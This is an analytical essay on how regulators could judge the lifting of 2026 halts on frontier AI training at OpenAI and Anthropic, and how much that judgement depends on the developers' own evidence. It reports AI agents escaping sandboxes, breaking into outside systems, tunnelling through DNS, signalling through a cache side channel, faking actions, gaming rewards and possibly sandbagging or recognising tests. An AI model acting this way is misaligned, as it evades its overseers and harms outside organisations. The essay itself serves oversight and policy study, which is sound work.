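# How far decisions to lift a halt on frontier AI depend on the developers' own safety evidence

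## What a deciding body must know before lifting a halt, and who holds that knowledge

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A small number of companies build them, including Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. A halt here means a stop to the training, internal use or release of a frontier system because someone thinks the work is too dangerous to continue, whether a government ordered the stop or the developer chose it. A resumption decision allows the work to continue, in full or in part. The deciding body could be a regulator, a minister, an international agency or, as at OpenAI in 2026, the company itself. It needs evidence that continuing is safe enough, and the company that wants to resume holds most of that evidence.

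In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company halted after that attack and after early signs that Astra, an upcoming model, might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It held back its largest planned run for longer while it trained and tested at smaller scale to gather more evidence about how the models behaved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the large run had restarted on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements, which OpenAI wrote itself, were in place.

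Suppose that OpenAI had needed a regulator's permission. It would submit test results and descriptions of its new defences, perhaps arranged as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The regulator would have to find out what the model can do, how it behaves when nothing indicates that it is being watched, whether containment and monitoring will work, and whether OpenAI has fixed whatever caused the halt.

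### The evidence, question by question

Testing what a model can do requires a copy of it. For a halted training run, only the developer has copies, called checkpoints, which it saved at successive points in training. Testing also takes effort and skill, because a model that fails a task on a first plain request may succeed with better tools, more attempts, extra training on similar tasks, or its trained-in refusals removed. The effort to draw out the most a model can do is called elicitation. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, and a reader can't detect this from the score alone.

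Outsiders get some of the means to do this well. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI said it had given assessors early checkpoints, selected evaluation results and models with fewer safety restrictions. By default it offers them models intended for release, and gives deeper access when it thinks an evaluation requires it. For gpt-oss, a set of models that anyone can download, OpenAI did the hardest elicitation itself. It trained the models further to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them, and asked outsiders to comment on the method. OpenAI reasoned that few organisations beyond the major laboratories had the infrastructure to run such experiments. That may well be true, but it means that outsiders reviewed OpenAI's worst-case experiment rather than running their own.

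A regulator also needs to know what was in the training data to judge whether a test score is reliable. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The company then worried about contamination, meaning that the answers might have been in the training data, and built a new test from 20 flaws that had come to light more recently. A regulator with only the perfect score would have had little chance of spotting the problem. Even with good tests, the regulator must extrapolate from the last checkpoint to later ones, because permission to continue training covers a model that does not exist yet.

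It is harder still to know how the model behaves unobserved, since every test is an observation. Models can sometimes recognise that they are in a test, which is called evaluation awareness. They may then behave better than they would outside it, or do worse on purpose, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. In September the company reported on a honeypot, a trap that leaves a forbidden shortcut within easy reach. It had built the trap from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark that the agents were working on when they attacked Hugging Face. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went for the forbidden targets in 56% of the tests, with its production safeguards off. OpenAI says Astra never did. That could mean that Astra respects limits or that it noticed the trap.

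To tell them apart, a regulator would want the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. It would also want the training data and the rewards, which show what behaviour the training encouraged. The developer holds all of these and restricts access to them. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, investigated the July attack on OpenAI's premises and included over 100 verbatim excerpts of chain of thought in its private report to the company. OpenAI cited intellectual property and allowed only thirty of them in the public version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), where METR paraphrased some of the others.

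Containment uses barriers to keep a model in training away from the internet and other systems, and monitoring tracks what the model does within those barriers. The evidence on both consists of network configurations, access logs, alerts and incident records, all on the developer's own machines. Large gaps in either can be invisible from outside. OpenAI acknowledged in August that, before the July attack, its monitoring had concentrated on the work it thought riskiest and did not cover every training and test run in which models used tools. Its new system scans a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, escalates suspicious cases to automated investigators, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a case coming to light. That description does not show how often the system misses something. To find out, a regulator would need the results of attempts to get past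 it, or the chance to make such attempts.

A deciding body must also know what caused the halt. When the cause is a model's misbehaviour, investigators have to examine its training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to ask whether the behaviour traces to particular reinforcement learning runs that rewarded it, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably deal with the root cause. METR thought a full inquiry might take weeks or months, but its actual inquiry into the July attack, with a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, took six days on site. The agreed scope left out how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards had worked and whether the planned remedies would be enough. METR also could not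 question the model behind most of the attack, the most direct piece of evidence, because OpenAI had sensibly deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

Some of what a regulator needs to know is not written down, so a regulator would depend on conversations with the developer's staff, and on staff feeling free to have them. METR's team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had assembled the data METR was reviewing. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that by early October OpenAI had fired three safety researchers who had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said that they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns, but the three dispute this and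 say they never got a written explanation of what they had mishandled (Hindustan Times, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*). Whichever account is right, the firings could discourage other staff from speaking openly. Wang fears that they will be "too afraid to tell the auditors" what is going on (The Hans India, *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*).

### Three sources of the gap

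First, the developer has information that others lack, and governments often learn of it because a company volunteers it. When OpenAI delayed Astra in August, a White House official said that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Legal duties may not reach a halted training run. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company assesses risks under Californian and European AI law, covers models that it has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally, so a model still in training could fall outside it. Even generous access has limits. In October Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems but withheld some categories of information that it said were at high risk of leaking, including model architectures, the models' internal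 designs. Architecture bears directly on how a model behaves unobserved, and the researchers whom OpenAI fired had been warning that new architectures might make models harder to understand or control, according to Hindustan Times.

A developer also chooses what evidence to share. For METR's first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, records of what single agents did and wrote, which it had found by searching for signs of the steps in the intrusion. METR noted in its draft that the data were incomplete. OpenAI then added an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board where the attack took shape, and METR significantly expanded and revised its report. Nothing in this points to bad faith, and METR praised the company's openness. A search for signs of intrusion probably turned up the worst behaviour rather than the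 best. But selection distorts the evidence whatever the motive, and a sample of intruders cannot show how many agents knew of the attack and stayed out of it. OpenAI can also influence what is published, because its standard contract terms, which it has released in part, require outside assessors to submit their work for approval before publishing it.

Finally, the developer may itself be mistaken. In September OpenAI paused training again after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company then set teams of AI agents to break out of its strengthened environments. By OpenAI's own account, the agents found misconfigured services and unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped their sandboxes (sealed environments), moved between systems and reached the live internet (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause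 over security concerns*). OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood found weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

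If a regulator had asked OpenAI in August whether its containment held, the company could have honestly said yes and been wrong. Its own records can also mislead it. METR estimates that agents deliberately faked actions in over 7% of the transcripts it studied, though as far as it could tell, only in small trials.

These failures need different remedies. More disclosure would help where the regulator only lacks information. It does little about selection unless the developer must hand over everything or an outsider chooses the sample, and it does nothing about errors the developer doesn't know it is making. The distinction between developer evidence and independent evidence therefore matters. Developer evidence is the tests, logs, research and arguments that the company produces and selects. Independent evidence is what someone else chose to gather and was able to check. A regulator can have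 a lot of developer evidence and very little independent evidence.

### Ratification

A regulator's approval is a ratification if the regulator would have approved on the same evidence even if the system were unsafe. The decision may still be correct, since the system may well be safe, but it gives the public no new reason to believe so.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Reading the upright bar as "given", the chance that a system is unsafe once the developer has reported a pass is

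$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{unsafe}) \, P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{unsafe}) \, P(\text{unsafe}) + P(\text{pass} \mid \text{safe}) \, P(\text{safe})}$$

Say that the regulator starts with a 20% chance that the system is unsafe, and that unsafe systems pass a certain test 10% of the time while safe ones pass it 90% of the time. (All these numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured them for a real model.) If the developer commits in advance to one test, runs it once and reports whatever comes out, a pass gives

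$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.02}{0.74} \approx 2.7\%$$

Of 1,000 such systems, 200 are unsafe, and 20 of those pass. The other 800 are safe, and 720 of those pass. So 20 of the 740 systems that pass are unsafe.

Now suppose the developer runs five independent versions of the test and reports only a pass. An unsafe system fails all five with probability $0.9^5$, about 59%, so it gets at least one pass about 41% of the time. A safe system almost always does. The regulator sees the same report as before, but the chance that the system is unsafe is now about 9.3%. If the developer would report a pass regardless of the results, the report provides no information about safety, and the chance stays at the initial 20%. Approval would then be pure ratification, and the best-of-five case is partway toward that.

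Suppose the system passed one version of the test and failed four. The chance that it is unsafe is about 99.5% if the regulator sees all five results, but 9.3% if it sees only the pass and knows that this was the best of five. Real test versions would not be fully independent, since they run on the same model and share many of the same faults, so five tries would help a developer somewhat less than this. They would still help, so the regulator has to know how the developer chose which results to report, as well as the results. If it assumes one test fixed in advance when the developer has picked the best of five, it will put the chance that the system is unsafe at 2.7% when it should be 9.3%.

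Error does similar damage even when the developer reports everything it knows. If half of the unsafe systems recognise the single honest test and behave as well as safe ones, unsafe systems overall pass half the time, and the chance that a system that passes is unsafe is about 12%.

How much weight Astra's clean record in the honeypot deserves depends on how many other tests OpenAI ran, how Astra did on them, and whether it recognised the trap. OpenAI promised more detail in the documentation at launch. It has also published findings that hurt it, such as its own agents' escapes, which shows that it does not report a pass whatever happens. That should raise an observer's trust in its other reports, but only so far, because its account of the escapes, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, came out on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed. For each way of making the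 resumption decision, an observer should ask what would make the deciding body's evidence come out differently if the system were unsafe.

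## What outsiders could check when OpenAI and Anthropic lifted their own halts in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their own work in 2026, and each decided for itself when to restart, without having to persuade a regulator. It is still useful to ask what a regulator could have known on the day of each restart beyond what the company told it.

The first case began in early July, before the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI's agents brought down a server running Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. They had been using it since May to pass messages to one another. According to OpenAI's August account, its security team opened an incident on 5 July, blocked a known way for agents to gain extra privileges, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the server. OpenAI then resumed cybersecurity evaluations. Later that month, according to its technical report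 on the attack, agents found a separate, previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, escaped their sandbox and reached Hugging Face's systems. A regulator asked to approve the July restart would have seen a list of genuine repairs, but could not have learned of the wider containment problem from OpenAI, because OpenAI's staff did not yet understand it.

### OpenAI's August restart

After the attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited and secure way of running code, then reviewed workloads one at a time to decide which could restart. By 18 August some had restarted, but a significant number of those involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure environments. OpenAI wrote that it intended to involve external organisations as its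 approach developed, but it mentioned no outsider who had taken part in these decisions.

OpenAI announced its two-week pause in reinforcement learning only after the pause had ended. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, pointed out that the company had not yet published a full technical account of the attack that had made new safeguards urgent. This made it difficult to say whether those safeguards were adequate. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the internal document that sets danger thresholds for its models. A regulator would therefore have had to judge the safeguards without a full account of the attack, and against a standard that was still being revised.

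OpenAI can disclose things faster than this. It concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, and it published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day.

While OpenAI held back its largest run, it planned to use smaller ones to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that a model acts as its developers intend. When OpenAI announced on 1 September that the large run had restarted on 28 August, it cited its new safety and security requirements but did not report the results of the smaller runs. The tests it did describe were of Astra, which it was about to release. One test placed Astra in an office task just after an automatic reviewer had refused it permission to do something, and Astra never tried to get round the refusal. This result is encouraging about Astra, but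 the delayed run was for future versions of the model.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's own investigation, published on 26 August, found that reinforcement learning may have encouraged the behaviour seen in the July attack. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when the tools they were meant to use were missing or broken, and some earned rewards for it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program exploited a flaw to reach the original, copied the answer and was rewarded for success.

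OpenAI said it was improving its reward models, the systems that score a model's behaviour in training, so that they would catch and discourage unsafe behaviour. Whether it had done enough by 28 August may be the most important question for the decision to restart reinforcement learning, and no outsider could answer it. METR's report came out two days before the restart, but it did not cover training, safeguards or remedies, so it gave almost no help in judging whether the restart was safe.

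The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to assess OpenAI's monitoring from the inside between 21 July and 11 August. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, but OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. The public summary came out on 22 October. So on the day the large run restarted, the public had no independent assessment of the old system, and nobody outside OpenAI had assessed the expanded one.

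OpenAI also had reasons to want the question settled. It said that the new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and that the security engineering had caused great cost and delay to its research. The company deserves some credit for accepting these burdens, but it is badly placed to judge how many weeks of caution are enough because each extra week adds to them.

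### The September escape

About three weeks later, an incident tested the new safeguards. OpenAI dates it to 20 September in a statement that ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) describes the incident, based on a report that OpenAI's alignment team published on 25 September. A model was asked to identify the author of a blog post from clues. When its search tool returned nothing useful, it tried to reach search engines directly and failed. It then found that the environment's DNS resolver, the service that looks up internet addresses, was forwarding queries to the outside, and it used those queries to put questions to a public chatbot.

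In August OpenAI had described network controls designed so that one compromised service would not, by itself, give a model unauthorised access to the internet. In September one misconfigured service was enough. OpenAI had also said that if staff could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false, it expected them to pause the activity. This time the monitors caught the behaviour in under 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it soon afterwards. The automatic stop failed, however, and someone cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later. (The 30-minute rule covered likely violations of critical security boundaries, and this alert may have ranked lower.)

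This does not make the August restart reckless. The model got limited access and asked a chatbot for help, and detection was quick, which is an improvement on July. Still, a regulator might have found one or both faults by testing the network controls and the automatic stop before approving the restart. Reading OpenAI's description of these safeguards would not have been enough.

OpenAI paused frontier training again. It added blocks at two independent layers, restricted DNS queries to approved addresses and record types, and decided not to resume training that model. It then used its own AI agents for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

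InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти знову намагалися обійти ізоляцію* (2026) reports that OpenAI built copies of its research infrastructure with extra monitoring and told teams of agents to reach the real internet, access resources outside their permitted area, or communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. The agents included the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra Cyber and one of OpenAI's internal frontier models. OpenAI gave them source code, configurations and documentation describing possible vulnerabilities. In some scenarios, it assumed that the inner defences had already failed and that an agent controlled the machine hosting its virtual environment. The exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens, the units in which models process text.

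The agents broke out of their sandboxes and also found that they could signal to each other by changing data in a processor's cache, its fast local memory, and timing how long the data took to load. OpenAI had kept a few outside connections for logging, metrics and authentication. It found that "almost every one of these services" had weaknesses that gave the agents limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

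In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, OpenAI claimed only that its agents did not discover any way to get online that was both easy to use and hidden from its monitors. This implies that they did find routes, so the reassurance depends on how hard those routes were to use and how well the monitors worked. The monitors had performed fairly well on 20 September, but METR and Redwood had found a way around the earlier version. Three weeks after training resumed, they still had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

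The exercise is much better evidence than a passed test, because OpenAI made things easy for the attackers and outsiders can confirm one of the findings. The agents found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and The Straits Times reports that the Brotli project has since released updated versions and published a record of the flaw.

Finding many flaws in an environment is strong evidence that it was unsafe, but much weaker evidence that it is safe after repairs. A regulator would want to know how many flaws a second search found in the repaired system compared with the first, and how much effort each flaw took to find. OpenAI itself cautioned that the number of tokens reflects the scale of the exercise and has no direct relation to the number of problems found, so a large total can't replace those results. A regulator would probably also want to use some of its own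 attackers, because OpenAI's models were looking for flaws in a system built to contain models like themselves, and a model that held back would have made the system look stronger than it was.

When training resumed on 1 October, OpenAI had published its report on the DNS incident but no account of what the red-teaming had found. It published that account and announced the restart on 23 October. By then, its review of past agent activity had led it to notify more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A body deciding whether to allow the restart would have wanted to know on 1 October how far that review had got.

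One restriction remains, as OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and says it will do so until better safeguards justify more access. Diario TI notes that the company did not specify those safeguards. OpenAI will apparently decide when they are sufficient. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use and from there to release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The safety cases behind these decisions now include high-compute red-teaming. The post also cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model that OpenAI held back to allow more time to meet its safety standards. Releasing that model later would be another resumption decision, and the procedure OpenAI describes doesn't require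 anyone outside the company to agree.

### Anthropic's quieter halts

Outsiders could check even less in Anthropic's case, because for most of August they didn't know about the halt. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported it the next day. Anthropic gave no exact dates, but the pause was probably under way, or only just over, when the first Axios article appeared.

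Anthropic called its halt because of incidents it had reported on 30 July. In three cases, its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests because an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic paused outside partners' cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own cyber evaluations. It also paused the higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model trains, for several weeks.

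By 31 August both sets of evaluations and most reinforcement learning were running again, but some high-risk training environments were still waiting for human review and others for an updated classifier, which automatically detects escape attempts. Anthropic made these decisions itself. Before restarting its own evaluations, it moved the high-risk ones to stronger isolation and installed a classifier that blocks an escape attempt before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. It asked outside testers to commit to practices such as sealed sandboxes and live monitoring. It also ran automated monitors over transcripts of its recent internal evaluations. The monitors found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox to reach outside systems, though models had used various misconfigurations.

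A LessWrong commentary, *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, points out that Anthropic did not say that it had found no attempted escapes. The commentary counts every attempt as an alignment failure, even an unsuccessful one. That may be too strict for judging containment, since a blocked attempt means the sandbox worked, but it seems right for judging the model, and a regulator would have needed to know the number of attempts.

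The only independent evidence available during the halt came from the UK government's AI Security Institute. On 4 August it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misconfigured sandbox could not explain those actions. In its first account, on 30 July, Anthropic had described its own incidents as closer to operational failures. A regulator with only that account might have concluded that sealing the test environments would fix the problem.

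In September Anthropic withdrew that description, which it had based on the models' chains of thought, where they kept calling the real internet a simulation. After further experiments it concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that they were reckless in pursuing their task. Anthropic had also undercounted the incidents. Its search of about 141,000 transcripts missed a batch that also had internet access. It found the batch in August while assembling transcripts for an outside investigation by METR, and the batch contained a fourth incident, from January. A much wider scan, of about 481 million transcripts, found no others of similar or worse severity. METR's investigation was still only planned when Anthropic announced that work had resumed.

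Anthropic tested its new safeguards against the known incidents and reported that the live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. A second set of monitors, which read the chain of thought afterwards, would have missed the worst incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify it as having no real stakes. An authority that received only the first result would have overestimated how well the safeguards worked.

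The August post also disclosed two earlier interventions. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began gaming its rewards, for instance by writing notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned. Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint saved before this behavior appeared. In April, it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month because it was creating new environments faster than it could vet them. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments in use for faults and reinstated each only after a fix.

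Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allow cheating, and in simulations the model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own rewards. Anthropic's publicly released models did nothing as bad in the same simulations. But the company admits that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about an environment as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer. It relies on the same kind of judgement to decide when the environments still on hold can return.

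The table lists the halts roughly in the order in which they began.

| Halt and restart | Who decided | Evidence for restarting | What outsiders had seen by then | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview training rolled back three days, February | Anthropic | A checkpoint from before the bad behaviour; changed environments | Nothing | About six months later |
| Changes to training environments frozen for about a month from April | Anthropic | Rebuilt software and review process; fixed environments certified again | Nothing | About three months after the freeze ended |
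| Cyber evaluations interrupted after an outage; resumed in July | OpenAI | One known route blocked, credentials removed, server rebuilt | Nothing | About seven weeks later |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning; over by 18 August | OpenAI | Hardened environments and wider monitoring | Two researchers had seen the older monitoring; their findings were unpublished | 18 August, after it had ended |
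| Largest reinforcement learning run; restarted 28 August | OpenAI | New requirements in place; results of smaller runs not given in the announcement | METR's report on the July attack, which excluded safeguards and remedies | Four days later |
| Cyber evaluations of unreleased models; resumed by 31 August | Anthropic | New classifier, stronger isolation, scan of transcripts, rules for partners | Anthropic's report of three incidents; the AI Security Institute's report of another | 31 August, within about a month |
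| Higher-risk training environments; most reinforcement learning resumed by 31 August, some environments still on hold | Anthropic | New classifier; manual review for some environments | The same two reports | 31 August, after several weeks of pause |
| Frontier training after the 20 September escape; resumed 1 October | OpenAI | Red-teaming by its own agents, followed by repairs | OpenAI's report on the escape | Pause: within five days. Restart: 22 days later |

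## The view that developers should prove safety and authorities should review the proof

In every halt of 2026, the company that wanted to resume also decided whether it could. The smallest change that would give an outsider that decision is to let an authority refuse, while the developer still gathers the evidence. The developer would explain in writing why resuming is safe, and the authority's experts would look for flaws in the argument. The halt would last until they stopped finding serious ones.

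This view has much in its favor. The developer knows its system best: an inspector would need months to know OpenAI's research clusters as well as the engineers who run them do, even though those engineers missed things. The developer would also pay for producing the evidence. An authority would need frontier models and a lot of computing power to repeat a red-teaming exercise as large as OpenAI's, but it could review one with only a few people who know what to ask.

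The burden of proof matters even more, because whoever carries it loses when the evidence is unclear. An authority that had to prove danger would need evidence it lacks. If the developer has to prove safety, the run stays halted while evidence is missing, and it is up to the developer to supply it.

Economists call the best version of this argument unravelling. Suppose the authority treats any evidence a developer withholds as bad. A developer whose containment tests went well will hand over the results. One with middling results will then do the same, because silence would group it with the developers whose results were bad. Eventually only the developers with the worst results stay silent, and the authority can infer from their silence that their results are bad.

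This approach works only if punishment deters developers from making false statements. The authority must also know what evidence it should be seeing, which is harder. If a developer runs five tests and reports only a pass, as in the earlier example, the authority cannot tell that results are missing and so cannot hold the omission against the developer.

### A safety case for resuming a training run

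The usual format for such a proof is the safety case, which Feakins and colleagues note comes from safety-critical industries.

A developer stopped reinforcement learning after a model escaped through a misconfigured service, and now wants to resume it. The developer first claims that if the run continues from its last checkpoint for four weeks in the repaired environment, the chance that the model breaks into an outside organisation's computers is below 0.2%. This claim is specific enough that it could turn out to be wrong. Three sub-claims support it, and each needs evidence, rests on an assumption and has conditions that would defeat it.

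| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance that the model makes a serious attempt to escape is at most 10% | Audit of the tasks that rewarded the original behaviour; tests with broken tools and a forbidden route left open | The model does not recognise the tests | Another task that rewards escapes; a later checkpoint that takes the forbidden route |
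| The chance that an attempt gets through containment is at most 10% | A second red-team attack, after the repairs | The attackers are as capable as the model will be in four weeks | The model beats the attackers on a hacking test; an untested change to the environment |
| The chance that monitors and the automatic stop fail to end an escape in time is at most 10% | Planted escape attempts; drills of the automatic stop | Planted attempts resemble real ones | A failed stop; more misses than the claim allows |

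Multiplying the three gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, which is inside the limit. (The numbers are again illustrative.)

A reviewer can check much of this evidence without access to the model, for example by asking how many escape attempts the developer planted. Monitors that miss 10% of attempts would still catch ten out of ten about 35% of the time, but they would catch thirty out of thirty only about 4% of the time. The developer therefore needs to plant roughly thirty attempts, and its monitors need to catch them all, before the evidence supports the 10% in the third row.

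The reviewer should also ask whether the defences fail together. The third number must be the chance that the stop fails when the model has already got past containment, and a model clever enough to do that may be better than average at evading monitors. If the stop fails in half of those cases, the total is 0.5% and the safety case no longer holds. In OpenAI's September incident, a network control and the automatic stop both failed. The reviewer would therefore want drills that start with the model already outside containment.

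The first row is the weakest because a model that recognises the tests could pass them all. A cautious reviewer might disregard it and assume that the model is certain to try to escape. The total would then be 1%, five times the limit, and the developer would have to strengthen the other two defences or request a more limited run, perhaps a shorter one or one without tools.

The conditions in the last column still apply after approval. If a new checkpoint outperforms the red team's models in the second week, the permission lapses. This partly solves the problem that nobody can test a model before it exists.

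The nearest real example is the section on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, although it covers models that Anthropic already had and does not argue for lifting a halt. One of the section's eight numbered claims is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed. Four sub-claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way Anthropic trained these models, and its tests of their alignment. Anthropic thinks that two of these, taken alone, make such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely".

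Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if no single mistake would undermine many of them at once. Underestimating evaluation awareness might be such a mistake. It would weaken the alignment tests and probably the argument from earlier models, whose good records came partly from tests. Anthropic acknowledges in the section's limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. A careful reader can see, without access to a model, that this limitation affects more than one sub-claim.

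### How METR's reviews of Anthropic have gone

Anthropic has let METR review its risk reports since 2025, and these reviews are the best available record of the approach in practice. The first covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which argued that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Anthropic's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The report considered nine routes, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. It relied mainly on the claims that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at long tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex ones, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

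For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a draft review by its own staff, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the internal evidence that Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's danger thresholds. For each claim, METR judged whether Anthropic had given enough information, whether its reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. Separating these questions is useful because a reviewer can agree with a conclusion and still find the argument for it poor.

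METR agreed that the risk was low but disputed some of the reasoning. Anthropic had argued that a model would have to work out how to hide its motives without writing anything down, and that Opus 4 could hardly do this. METR replied that training might have taught the model to leave such reasoning out. It also thought that Opus 4 might recognise a test without reasoning about it, and that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or training data.

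METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm because METR's judgement depended on them. One was that the company had not penalised the model for writing down bad intentions. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic checked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A follow-up question was enough to expose what was apparently an honest mistake. The subject came up again in the August 2026 report, whose topics, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, include "quite a lot" of grading pressure on the chain of thought.

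An earlier version of METR's pilot review listed 23 issues with Anthropic's safety argument, six of them significant, and the final version listed 12, three of them significant. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems, as a review is meant to prompt, but the models were the same throughout and only the argument for them had improved. A developer that may revise its safety case until reviewers have no objections left is in a similar position to one that may repeat a test until it passes. An authority should probably keep the first draft and publish its objections to it.

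METR has since done something like this. In May 2026 it published two reviews of one section of Anthropic's February risk report. One reviewed the text as it stood and the other anticipated Anthropic's corrections; METR (2026) recommended that readers use the original. In that section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had done too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to rule anything out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

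METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the survey could not support the conclusion. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which all 16 participants could have chosen while believing that the chance was 40%. Five of the 16 at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five, but not the 11 who had given reassuring answers, and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

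Anthropic said the five had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them, though it had only summaries of the conversations. Still, checking only the unwelcome answers can move a result in only one direction.

METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of science. A halted training run has no such public record. An authority reviewing a safety case of the same quality for such a run would have good reason to reject it.

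Later reviews went further into Anthropic's private material. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If a threshold like this decided when work must stop or could resume, this disagreement would be about whether to stop or resume.

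Another difficulty is that reviews can take much longer than a halt. The pilot review ran from 20 August to 28 October 2025, almost ten weeks, and the review of the February report took about nine. OpenAI's September halt lasted 11 days. The reviews were new to both sides and nobody needed them finished before restarting a run, so an authority could surely move faster, and it would also be under far more pressure to finish.

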